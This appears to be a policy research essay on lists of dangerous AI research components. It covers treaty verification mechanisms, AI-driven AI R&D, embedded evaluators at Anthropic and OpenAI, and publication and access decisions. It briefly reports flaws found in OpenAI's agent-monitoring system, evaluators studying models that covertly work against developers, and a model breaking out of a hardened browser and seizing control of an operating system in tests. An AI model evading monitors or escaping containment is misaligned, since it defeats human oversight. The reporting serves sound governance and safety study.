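Scher's paper of June 2026 takes up a harder problem than guiding a reading list. He asks how governments could check that other governments were obeying a ban on certain AI research, such as the prohibited tier in MIRI's draft treaty. He describes 28 mechanisms in four groups:

- **Covert projects (8):** whistleblower programmes, intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers, and searches under an international warrant.
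- **Declared organisations (12):** resident auditors, automated review of code, registered plans, record-keeping, and tests for unexplained gains in models.
- **Chips in known locations (5):** checks on what a training run contains, and classifiers that look for banned research in the requests people send to AI models.
- **Non-proliferation (3):** keeping AI systems that can do research, and the best current methods, from spreading.

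Five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. One is for world leaders to declare publicly that secret AI research is a serious offence, even when a superior orders it.

Many of the mechanisms have precedents. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. American nuclear power stations have had resident government inspectors since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but none has ever done so. This is a risk for any treaty that relies on members to demand inspections, because a government may prefer tolerating a suspicion to starting a diplomatic row.

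Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the best way to find covert projects. For declared organisations, he favours automated review of code and of what people ask AI models to do. But a year earlier, Barnett and colleagues, including Scher, had rated automated auditors "low" for technological readiness, meaning that not even working prototypes existed. Tools for finding bugs in code have improved since, but an auditing system also has to resist manipulation and convince a rival state that it examined everything.

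He also favors reviewing training runs on large monitored clusters for undisclosed methods. A covert team might discover a method on a few chips, but it would probably want a large cluster to make full use of it. Inspectors would need a record of which methods were already known, so this mechanism depends on something close to a component list.

Undeclared data centres are the hardest problem. A government could use one both to test ideas and to run AI systems that do research. For now, a secret project also needs scarce human experts, and people may notice when those experts disappear from public work. Once AI systems can do the research, the project will need only the chips. Barnett says that a state with nothing to hide may still refuse to let rivals into its military sites, and then has no easy way to prove that those sites contain no data centre. Satellite images, electricity use and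 purchase records could help. The mechanisms seem well suited to companies that generally obey the law, but much less suited to a state determined to evade them.

### AI systems that do the research

AI companies have begun to measure how much of their research their own models do. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can handle well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to do. Both companies took their own measurements, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

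This shift also makes ordinary oversight harder. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of code had become a bottleneck at Anthropic by June. If reviewers can't keep up, a listed technique could enter a company's code without anyone there giving it much thought.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team examined data on staffing, training compute and models that Anthropic hadn't released, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true factor could be from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

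METR's approach resembles a search for unexplained gains. Suppose a developer uses 5 times more training compute for a new model than for its previous one, but the new model performs as if it had used 20 times more. The remaining factor of 4 must come from something else, such as better algorithms or data. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

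Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are handled, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

Access to unreleased models changed the estimate. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, while METR's main figure from the company's benchmark index was 1.9 because it included newer models that were still internal. Someone who could test only public models would have seen a slower trend.

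The material Anthropic removed from the report is what would interest a list-keeper most. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from speeding up rival developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap.

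The redacted evidence presumably included some components that such a list would name. His reason is fair, and also convenient for a company with competitors. METR was at least able to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and to describe in general terms what kinds were missing, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. But they can't use the report to add an entry to the list.

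### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on 12 September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. They could watch models during training, talk to staff and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments.

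OpenAI had already tried a small version of this. For three weeks in July and August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several weaknesses, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had fixed the problems affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. The public received only a broad summary, and the evaluators weren't free to disclose OpenAI's redactions.

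Anthropic has gone further since the pledges. In October it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly object to them. Other evaluators get less. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need the company's approval to publish.

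Even METR's team has no general access to model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work with other companies, but says it will usually share such details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. Its caution is understandable, but new designs are among the things a component list would most need to cover.

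OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and they are narrower:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

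In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and they won't check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

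The criticism seems right about the pledge, but the agreements still let outsiders examine models in training, which hardly any could do a year earlier. Neither company set up these arrangements to find out which techniques produce dangerous capabilities, but asking evaluators whether any listed component had produced a large gain would be a modest extension.

Independence is a harder problem. The companies choose their evaluators, and Anthropic pays Accenture, with which it already had a business partnership. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter from a group of evaluators arguing against such commercial ties. The arrangements are also voluntary, so a company could end them if the findings became inconvenient.

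### Surveillance, chilled research and political abuse

Some of the most intrusive mechanisms are among the easiest to set up. Barnett and colleagues rate the tracking of key researchers "high" for readiness, meaning that it faces no technical obstacle. They acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, but argue that controlling a dangerous system once it exists would require much more invasive ones. That argument is somewhat persuasive for readers who expect such systems soon. It also relies on the assumption that governments given these powers early will not seek the more invasive ones later.

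Screening people has the same arithmetical problem as screening papers, and the false positives do more harm. Suppose, again as an illustration, that an agency monitors 30,000 researchers, 10 of whom belong to a secret project, using methods as accurate as the classifier. It would flag 9 of the 10, along with about 1,500 innocent people. An innocent researcher under investigation may lose a job or a visa, while a harmless paper flagged by mistake only has to wait for review. Scher includes polygraphs among his 28 mechanisms but concedes that scientists haven't established their reliability for screening.

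Monitoring can also discourage legitimate work. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. He largely intends that reduction, but researchers can't always tell whether their project is permitted, so some would abandon permitted work too. A list used only to choose which research to read should have a much smaller effect, if its keeper says clearly that an entry is not an accusation.

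OpenAI has already had a dispute over something similar. In October it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that one of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes his account, and outsiders can't tell who is right, but if employees believe Balesni, evaluators will learn less from them.

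Scher names political repression as a risk and proposes safeguards. Automated tools would examine code and report only findings relevant to compliance, and people would review the material only when necessary. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, would approve searches. A researcher's own government might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by foreign inspectors.

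The automated tools are a good idea if they work, since they could keep a company's secrets from its rivals and spare employees from having a stranger read everything they write. But they don't prevent abuse by whoever decides what the tools look for. The other two safeguards mainly protect states from each other. A researcher whose own government wants to silence her gains nothing from having its officials present. She would need a lawyer, an independent appeal and a limit on how long anyone could keep her records.

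How much monitoring is justified therefore depends on what is monitored. A research institute could start screening published papers and code immediately, without intruding on anyone. Inspecting the few frontier companies is also reasonable, because they have the most dangerous systems and already keep detailed records of their work. The evidence behind any component list that could exist today is too weak to justify surveillance of individual researchers, which would be hard to defend outside a treaty that governments had already decided they needed.

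Scher rates protected channels for whistleblowers among the most effective mechanisms and among the least invasive. They require no new technology, but they do require a law that stops employers from punishing people who use them, and some agreement about what an employee may tell an outsider when the evidence of danger is also a trade secret.

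## Using a list to decide what to publish

Suppose a research team discovers that its new training method falls under an entry on a component list. The argument for keeping the method secret has four premises:

1. Publication would materially help somebody reach a dangerous capability.
2. Keeping the method secret would delay that person.
3. The delay is worth more than the scrutiny, better defences and ordinary benefits that publication would bring.
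4. The people deciding will judge all this competently and honestly.

A good list entry supports only the claim that the method would help produce a dangerous capability. The team learns little from it about how long the method would stay secret if they didn't publish it, or what anyone would do with the extra time.

### Whom publication helps

A published result can help attackers, defenders or both. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) analyses which side gains more. How much attackers gain depends on whether they would have acquired the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the result but not to discover it themselves.

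The zone depends on what the team publishes. An original idea helps strong teams that hadn't thought of it. Code mostly helps weaker teams, because a strong team could write its own from the paper. Trained weights help people who can't afford the training run. In the cyberattack example, a paper on a new training method might help a state with a large data centre, while ready-made scaffolding might be more useful to the criminal group with $5 million. A list entry should therefore record which part of a project to withhold and from whom.

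An article can help someone build a weapon even if it is far from a full set of instructions. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin thought a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large industry and a group of talented scientists. But he thought the article might let a medium-sized country "move faster" by helping it avoid some approaches that don't work. The author claimed that his facts were already public. Warren answered that some of them weren't, and that finding and combining the relevant ones had taken skill.

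Researchers often argue that somebody else will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set this argument aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, two laboratories with interchangeable datasets could each use the other as an excuse to publish. The advice suits a conference or a group of companies that can adopt a common rule. A team acting alone also needs to know what withholding its result would achieve if others might publish it anyway.

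### How long a secret lasts

The best-known recent case is OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024. OpenAI announced that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, and published charts showing that scores rose with more compute in training and at inference, but it did not publish the method. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

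On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar scores on mathematics and programming tests. It also published R1's weights and a paper on how it was trained. The core of the method was fairly simple. For an experimental version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek had its existing base model write several answers to each problem, checked them automatically, and adjusted the weights to favour answers that did better than the group's average. DeepSeek had published this way of comparing answers in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview.

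OpenAI kept its method secret, and a working method became public about four months after o1-preview's release, but secrecy may have caused only part of that delay. If DeepSeek would have needed two months to copy a published method, secrecy added a little over two months. DeepSeek had a preview of R1 running by 20 November, ten weeks after o1-preview, so it may already have been far along when o1-preview came out, in which case secrecy added almost no delay.

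Secrecy may also last longer than this. Reuters reported on a reasoning project at OpenAI in November 2023, more than a year before R1. Every competitor then learned from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked, and a laboratory that announced nothing might have kept its lead for longer. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how closely R1's method matches OpenAI's. R1 is also a famous case because the secret came out, and methods that are still secret don't appear in any such comparison.

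In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as widening slightly since October 2025. Scores for individual models are less certain than these averages. Kimi K2.6, an open model, scored 151.6 with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3, which overlaps the interval for GPT-5.5. The lag also varies by task. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

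This lag is between released models, but a list-keeper wants to know the lag between methods. An open developer may know a method for months before it has the chips to use it, or may get similar results by training on a closed model's outputs without ever learning the method. A closed developer may use a model internally long before releasing it. Open models stayed within months of the leading closed laboratories' models throughout this period, even though those laboratories kept most of their recent methods secret. This is decent evidence that keeping general methods secret doesn't delay others by years. It provides almost no evidence about specialised datasets, which few people are trying to reproduce.

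The delay also depends on how many teams are close to the same result. Suppose each rival team would take two years on average to find and publish a method, with the same chance of success every month. With one rival, withholding the method gains two years on average. With ten independent rivals, it gains about two and a half months. If eight of the ten also agree to withhold the method, the expected delay rises to a year. A common rule can therefore gain more time than any team could gain alone, although a single team that refuses to join can undo much of the gain.

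Court orders can fail in the same way. On 9 March 1979, Warren first stopped *The Progressive* from printing its article. Others then published the information, and the magazine printed the article in November, eight months after the first order, according to the Free Speech Center's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*.

### What the delay is worth

Warren thought even a temporary delay could matter a great deal. He noted that Germany had developed its V-1 and V-2 weapons too late to affect the outcome of the Second World War. For AI, whether a delay of a few months matters depends mostly on how defenders use the time.

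Suppose an attack does $20 million of damage a month until defences are ready. Attackers need two months to turn a published method into an attack, and defenders need six months to prepare once they know about it. If the team publishes immediately, the attacks last four months before defences are ready and do $80 million of damage. If the team says nothing for four months and then publishes, the damage is still $80 million, only later, because defenders don't start preparing until publication. If the team warns defenders privately and publishes four months later, defences are ready when the attacks begin, and there is no damage.

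In computer security, a researcher who finds a software flaw usually tells the company that makes the software, waits for it to write a patch, and then publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that this suits software because patches fully repair the flaw, spread through automatic updates, and often take only weeks to write. Attackers also have a reasonable chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy offers little protection.

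Other kinds of knowledge are much harder to defend against. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge is worse still, because it helps someone build a bomb but doesn't help anyone protect themselves from one.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse, like a flaw in a physical lock, is often harder to fix than a software flaw, because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and nobody can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Software that detects fake speech might help, but somebody would have to run it on ordinary calls, which would cost money, reduce privacy and cause false alarms. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their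 fakes. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to help detect such text. When they discarded the articles that their detector caught, it did worse on the rest until they retrained it on many new examples.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would harm security in a significant fraction of risky AI cases. They deliberately left out benefits unrelated to security, such as better medicine and economic growth, so their conclusion isn't a recommendation to withhold research. They also wrote when the main worry was fake text and speech. AI systems now find and exploit software flaws, which defenders can patch, so publishing research on automated cyberattacks may help defenders more than publishing research on fake voices did. But a patch protects a company only once it is installed, and a method that finds thousands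 of flaws could overwhelm a hospital's small IT department.

Withholding is most valuable when a defence is feasible but slow to develop, and someone is working on it. When no defence is possible, the choice is less clear. Publication gives defenders almost nothing, which favours secrecy, but secrecy only delays the harm by a few months.

It can be hard to know whom to warn. The Partnership on AI, a group of technology companies, academics and civil society organisations, points out that a company such as Microsoft or Apple is clearly responsible for flaws in its software, but no one has that role for human eyesight, which realistic fake video exploits. A research team could tell researchers who work on detecting fake video, but anyone can claim to be one, and looking for the right people may reveal what the team wants to keep secret. An entry on a component list could help by naming the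 organisations that would need a warning.

### Whose judgement to trust

Google DeepMind's publication rules show how hard it is to separate caution from self-interest. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing current and former staff, that the company had made it harder to publish research. It placed a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before publishing.

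A six-month embargo might give defenders time to prepare or give Google time to launch a product. Other details in the report are better evidence of Google's motive. One employee said the company wouldn't publish a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than a rival. Such a paper could embarrass Google but would seldom help anyone build a weapon. An employee also said the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT, although a person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws. The commercial motive seems well supported, but the report doesn't rule out a safety motive as well, and the same method can be both dangerous and profitable.

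OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training data and training method out of its 2023 report on the model, citing both competition and safety. Anthropic gave a similar reason for withholding the causes of its faster progress in 2026, saying that the details would give others a roadmap.

A company's motives for withholding methods affect which ones it withholds and for how long. A dangerous method stays secret whatever the reason for withholding it, but a company that cares mainly about profit will choose methods by their commercial value, which is a poor guide to danger, as it is with laboratories' private lists. Such a company will also probably lift its embargo when competitors catch up, whether or not anyone has prepared a defence.

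The Partnership on AI warned early on that companies might withhold research to protect their intellectual property and claim they were being responsible. It also described pressures to publish. A company that gives away widely used software can gain power over a market, and academics need publications to get jobs, so university researchers aren't neutral judges of their own papers either.

Outside review would help with both biases. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) suggested panels of experts from outside the organisation and a record of papers rejected because of their risks, listing each paper's subfield and its researchers' employers. Such a record could show whether a company's reviewers mostly stopped papers that would have helped its competitors. Outside reviewers would still disagree about the danger. Judge Warren considered appointing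 a panel of experts in the *Progressive* case and decided it would only add to the conflicting opinions he already had.

### Between full release and silence

The choice is rarely between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The table draws mainly on options that the Partnership on AI describes.

| Option | What the team does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Publishes on a fixed date, once safeguards are ready, or when a rival is about to publish | The time is wasted if nobody prepares |
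| Stages | Releases weaker versions first and watches how people use them | Misuse of a weak version may not resemble misuse of a strong one |
| Omitted details | Announces the result but leaves out data, code or important settings | Other researchers can't check the result, and skilled readers may work out the rest |
| Limited circulation | Shares the work with vetted researchers or affected companies | Vetting is slow, and recipients can leak |
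| Review before publication | Asks people inside or outside the organisation to judge the risk | Reviewers may share the team's interests or blind spots |

A team can combine these options, and small omissions can sometimes greatly reduce the potential for misuse. According to the Partnership on AI, training code that runs on one processor is much less open to misuse than code that anyone can easily scale to hundreds. A team could also release a small part of a dataset, so that others can evaluate the results but not train a strong model.

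Researchers who delay a paper risk losing credit for the discovery. To protect their claim, they can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the paper's text. Nobody can reconstruct the paper from the hash, but once the paper appears, anyone can confirm that the text existed when the hash was published. A hash doesn't help a young researcher who needs a readable publication to get a job. The Partnership on AI suggests a log of accepted but delayed papers that researchers could show to employers.

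AI researchers began to discuss these options seriously around 2018. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published that year, proposed assessing the risks of work in areas of special concern before publishing it, and sharing some work only with people who met certain conditions.

OpenAI put one option into practice a year later with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. In February 2019 it published a paper and a small version of the model but held back the larger ones because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the largest that November.

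Two master's students at Brown University had already published their own version in August to show that a malicious group could do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, objected that computer security researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw. The comparison isn't quite fair, because no patch for fake text was coming. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI, arguing that such models weren't dangerous. He later defended the immediate release of his own team's model by arguing that the dangers made openness more important.

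OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics could say that the delay was unnecessary, while supporters could say that a trial run on a fairly harmless model was the right way to learn. The GPT-2 release is weak evidence about withholding methods, because OpenAI withheld the trained weights but described the method in its paper.

The Partnership on AI then made six recommendations for researchers, research managers, and conferences and journals. It also collected examples of what goes wrong when each organisation acts alone. If a team withholds its training data for safety reasons, a conference that requires public data might reject its paper. If a company delays a system to work on safeguards, a competitor might use the time to launch a similar system without any.

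### Current policies and what researchers accept

Laboratories' stated publication policies are mostly short and general. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing, while sharing safety research would become more important. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally doesn't publish capabilities research because it doesn't want to speed up progress. DeepSeek has continued to describe its training methods in detail. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities with each other, but the public learns little about what they share.

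Some safety organisations have been stricter. MIRI decided in 2018 to keep new technical research private unless it had a reason to publish. Conjecture, a London company, adopted a policy in 2022 that sorted projects into public, private and secret, and named the people allowed to know about each secret project. Both organisations are small, and their rules would be harder to enforce in a company with thousands of employees.

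AI conferences have mainly tried to make researchers think about the consequences of their work. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, required each paper to include a statement on its broader impact, and rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds. The next year it replaced the statement with a checklist. ICML, another leading conference, introduced an impact statement in 2024, but gave authors a stock sentence to use if they had nothing particular to report. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute had worried that such statements would become an "ethics stamp" on poorly conceived research. It recommended that researchers consider the impact before they start, and that publication requirements increase with the risk.

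Conference review also often comes too late to keep a method private, because many researchers post their papers online before they submit them. Rejecting such a paper only denies it prestige. None of these public policies appears to rely on a maintained list of components.

The main survey of researchers' attitudes, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), is now old. In autumn 2019 it went to 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 answered at least some of the questions. Of these, 59% agreed that research institutions should review work for possible harm before publication, though only 20% agreed strongly.

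The answers about what to share are more awkward for anyone keeping a component list, because researchers were most attached to openness about methods, which make up much of such a list. Of the respondents, 84% said that researchers must always share a general description of a paper's methods, while only 22% said the same of the trained model. The survey took place three years before ChatGPT's release, and respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities. Opinions may well have changed, but nobody seems to have repeated these questions on a similar scale.

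### Safety research that also raises capability

Some of the hardest publication decisions concern research that makes AI systems both safer and more capable. Training on human preferences is the standard example. Safety researchers helped develop it as a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. InstructGPT's large gains in following instructions suggest that the method also made language models far more useful.

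Research that only tries to understand models can have a similar effect. In March 2022, safety researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and continue it. By the end of the year, a team including Daniel Fu and Tri Dao, who had developed FlashAttention, was using small tests based on this behaviour to design an alternative to attention. The Anthropic researchers probably couldn't have predicted this use. Such effects can also be small. In this case, transformers remained the standard design.

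One way to judge these cases is to convert the capability gain into time. Suppose a training change makes deception easier to detect and has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a gain of 1.5 equals log 1.5 divided by log 3, or 0.37 years of progress. Publication would give developers who lack the method a one-time gain of four or five months. Someone who thinks better detection of deception outweighs that speedup should publish. The figure leaves out any effect on a specific dangerous capability, which might be larger.

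The decision also depends on whether the safety benefit requires publication. A method that makes models safer and cheaper to train will appeal to any company that hears of it, so sharing it privately with the main developers could achieve most of the benefit. A method that makes models safer but slower needs public attention, because customers and regulators can't press for something they don't know about. Publishing it is also less risky, since it doesn't improve performance. Private sharing, however, leaves out universities and smaller developers, who may need the method most.

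Tests for dangerous capabilities raise a related problem, because testers have to build good scaffolding to find out what a model could do for an attacker, and that scaffolding would help an attacker too. Testers can usually publish the score, the type of task and the number of attempts, and give the scaffolding only to the developer and other testers. Readers would have to take more on trust, but they would still learn that the model is dangerous.

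### When a government orders secrecy

An American company may keep its own research secret for almost any reason. The First Amendment becomes an obstacle when the government bans publication.

Warren allowed such a ban in the *Progressive* case, citing a "disparity of risk". Wrongly ruling against the magazine would violate an important right, but others could later correct the mistake, whereas wrongly ruling against the government might lead to nuclear war. His reasoning resembles the argument for delaying a risky paper, and it has the same weakness as the entry rule, since it could justify almost any restriction if the claimed catastrophe is large enough.

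Warren also had a stronger legal basis than a judge would have in an AI case today, because the Atomic Energy Act specifically prohibited the disclosure and no equivalent statute covers AI research. He contrasted the article with the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions on Vietnam that the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish in 1971. Those documents concerned events 3 to 20 years old, and in his view the government had shown little risk from publishing them beyond embarrassment.

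The legal protection for code comes largely from disputes over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper. The government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in *Bernstein* that this requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The opinion is not binding, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government relaxed its rules before any new ruling. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

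*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) applies these precedents to AI and concludes that the First Amendment may protect some algorithms and outputs but doesn't rule out regulation. Training algorithms are probably protected, because engineers write, read and discuss them. Weights have a weaker claim, because they instruct a machine and nobody uses them to explain an idea. MIRI, where Scher supervised the study, describes it as a starting point because the subject is outside the institute's expertise. If courts accept the distinction, weights would get the least legal protection and written methods the most, so a government would find it hardest to suppress written methods, which are also the hardest entries to track.

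The wording of a list would also affect whether courts upheld a law against publishing research on the listed techniques. Such a law would restrict speech because of its subject, and courts usually uphold those laws only if they serve a compelling interest and restrict little more speech than necessary. A law that listed "reinforcement learning" would almost certainly fail that test, but one that listed only instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous would have a better chance. In 2010, in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways to settle disputes, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States.

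A government could instead require a licence before publication. The licensing system would need clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court for applicants, and officials would have to justify each refusal. They would struggle to meet these requirements using a component list based on low-grade evidence. A public list in the United States is therefore most useful as advice that researchers are free to ignore, or as a condition that a funder attaches to its grants.

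The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half the country's Nobel laureates, proposed something similar in the *Progressive* case. It urged the two sides to settle out of court and predicted that other technologies, such as genetic engineering, would raise the same conflict.

### The case for open research

The strongest argument for openness is that a company that withholds a method it discovered can go on using it. Secrecy leaves a few people in control of a method that thousands could otherwise study. It also helps the leading company stay ahead, so anyone who fears that a small group will build an AI system far ahead of everyone else's should be wary of secrecy.

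Outsiders also can't tell what the leader is doing. Shevlane and Dafoe take the risks of publication seriously, but they acknowledge that open research lets people see what laboratories are working on and hold them accountable. A government can't prepare for a new training method that it first learns about when a finished product appears. Even whoever maintains a component list depends on published research, since most of the measured gains in this field come from public methods.

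Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. When DeepSeek submitted its R1 paper to the journal *Nature*, reviewers prompted the company to add information about its training data and the model's safety. Researchers can dispute whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities only because they can repeat published methods on models they can download. At a closed laboratory, a wrong answer to that question might go uncorrected for years, and the company's safety tests might depend on it.

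Secrecy is certain to do widespread harm, while its benefits are speculative. Every withheld method delays medical research, education and useful software, and students and researchers outside the richest companies lose the most. Their losses don't make the news, so people don't usually compare them with the harm that secrecy is supposed to prevent. Secrecy can also become a habit that is hard to reverse, because students who are trained to ask permission before they publish may keep doing so throughout their careers.

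These arguments against withholding general techniques are very strong. R1 suggests that such secrets may not last long. Keeping them also means losing large benefits, and the company that keeps the secret usually profits from it. On present evidence, a list should not lead anyone to withhold a method merely because it makes models more capable.

The arguments are weaker for a narrow component that few people need. A laboratory with new measurements on dangerous pathogens can announce that the data exist, report how much they improve a model, and let outside reviewers examine them, without publishing the data. The public could still debate what to do. Warren likewise saw no reason why citizens needed the technical details of the hydrogen bomb to discuss nuclear policy.

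Advocates of openness can fairly object that the definition of a narrow component will expand once officials and companies are used to applying it. The best protection is to make publication the default and require a justification for secrecy. A team that wants to withhold something should have to write down whom it expects to delay, for roughly how long, and which defenders will use the time. An outside reviewer should check those answers when the delay ends. If no defender has started work by then, extending the delay will probably achieve no more than the first delay did.

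## Using a list to decide who gets access

Unlike a decision to publish a paper, a decision about access can vary by person and purpose, and the owner can change it later. The owner of a hosted model, one that runs on the owner's computers, can let a hospital's security team use it to analyse malware, log the team's requests, and withdraw access a month later.

Restricting access to a component depends on the owner keeping the only copy. In February 2023, Meta sent the weights of its first Llama model to researchers it had approved, and somebody posted them online about a week later. After that, people could run the model without Meta's approval.

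### Levels for each kind of component

| Component | Possible levels, from strict to loose | What the owner can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Inspection on the developer's premises; a copy for a vetted laboratory; public download | Nothing, once a copy has left |
| Hosted model | Vetted users only; everyone, with dangerous requests blocked; everyone, without blocks | Future use, but not earlier answers |
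| Specialised tool | The owner's staff run it and hand over results; customers run it with fixed settings; customers direct it | Future use, unless customers have a copy |
| Training data | Summary figures; analysis inside a secure computer system; download under contract | Future analysis, but not downloaded copies or models trained on them |
| Internal methods | A few named employees; all research staff; a partner company | Very little, because people remember them |

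Anthropic already uses several levels of access for tools. Its *Cyber Verification Program*, a set of rules for vetted security professionals, lets a security firm use Claude for clients if the firm's own staff operate the model and review what they deliver. A firm can also apply to sell a defensive product in which customers can't direct the model. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

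Even hosted access is only partly reversible. A user who has lost access still has any attack code the model wrote, and may have trained another model on its answers.

### Restricted cyber abilities in 2026

Before OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, it concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

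OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities. It planned to extend access to more defenders through Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of its programme for vetted security professionals. Fortune (2026) reported that at launch, Daybreak customers could use Astra for common defensive tasks, but only certain partners could use its most advanced abilities.

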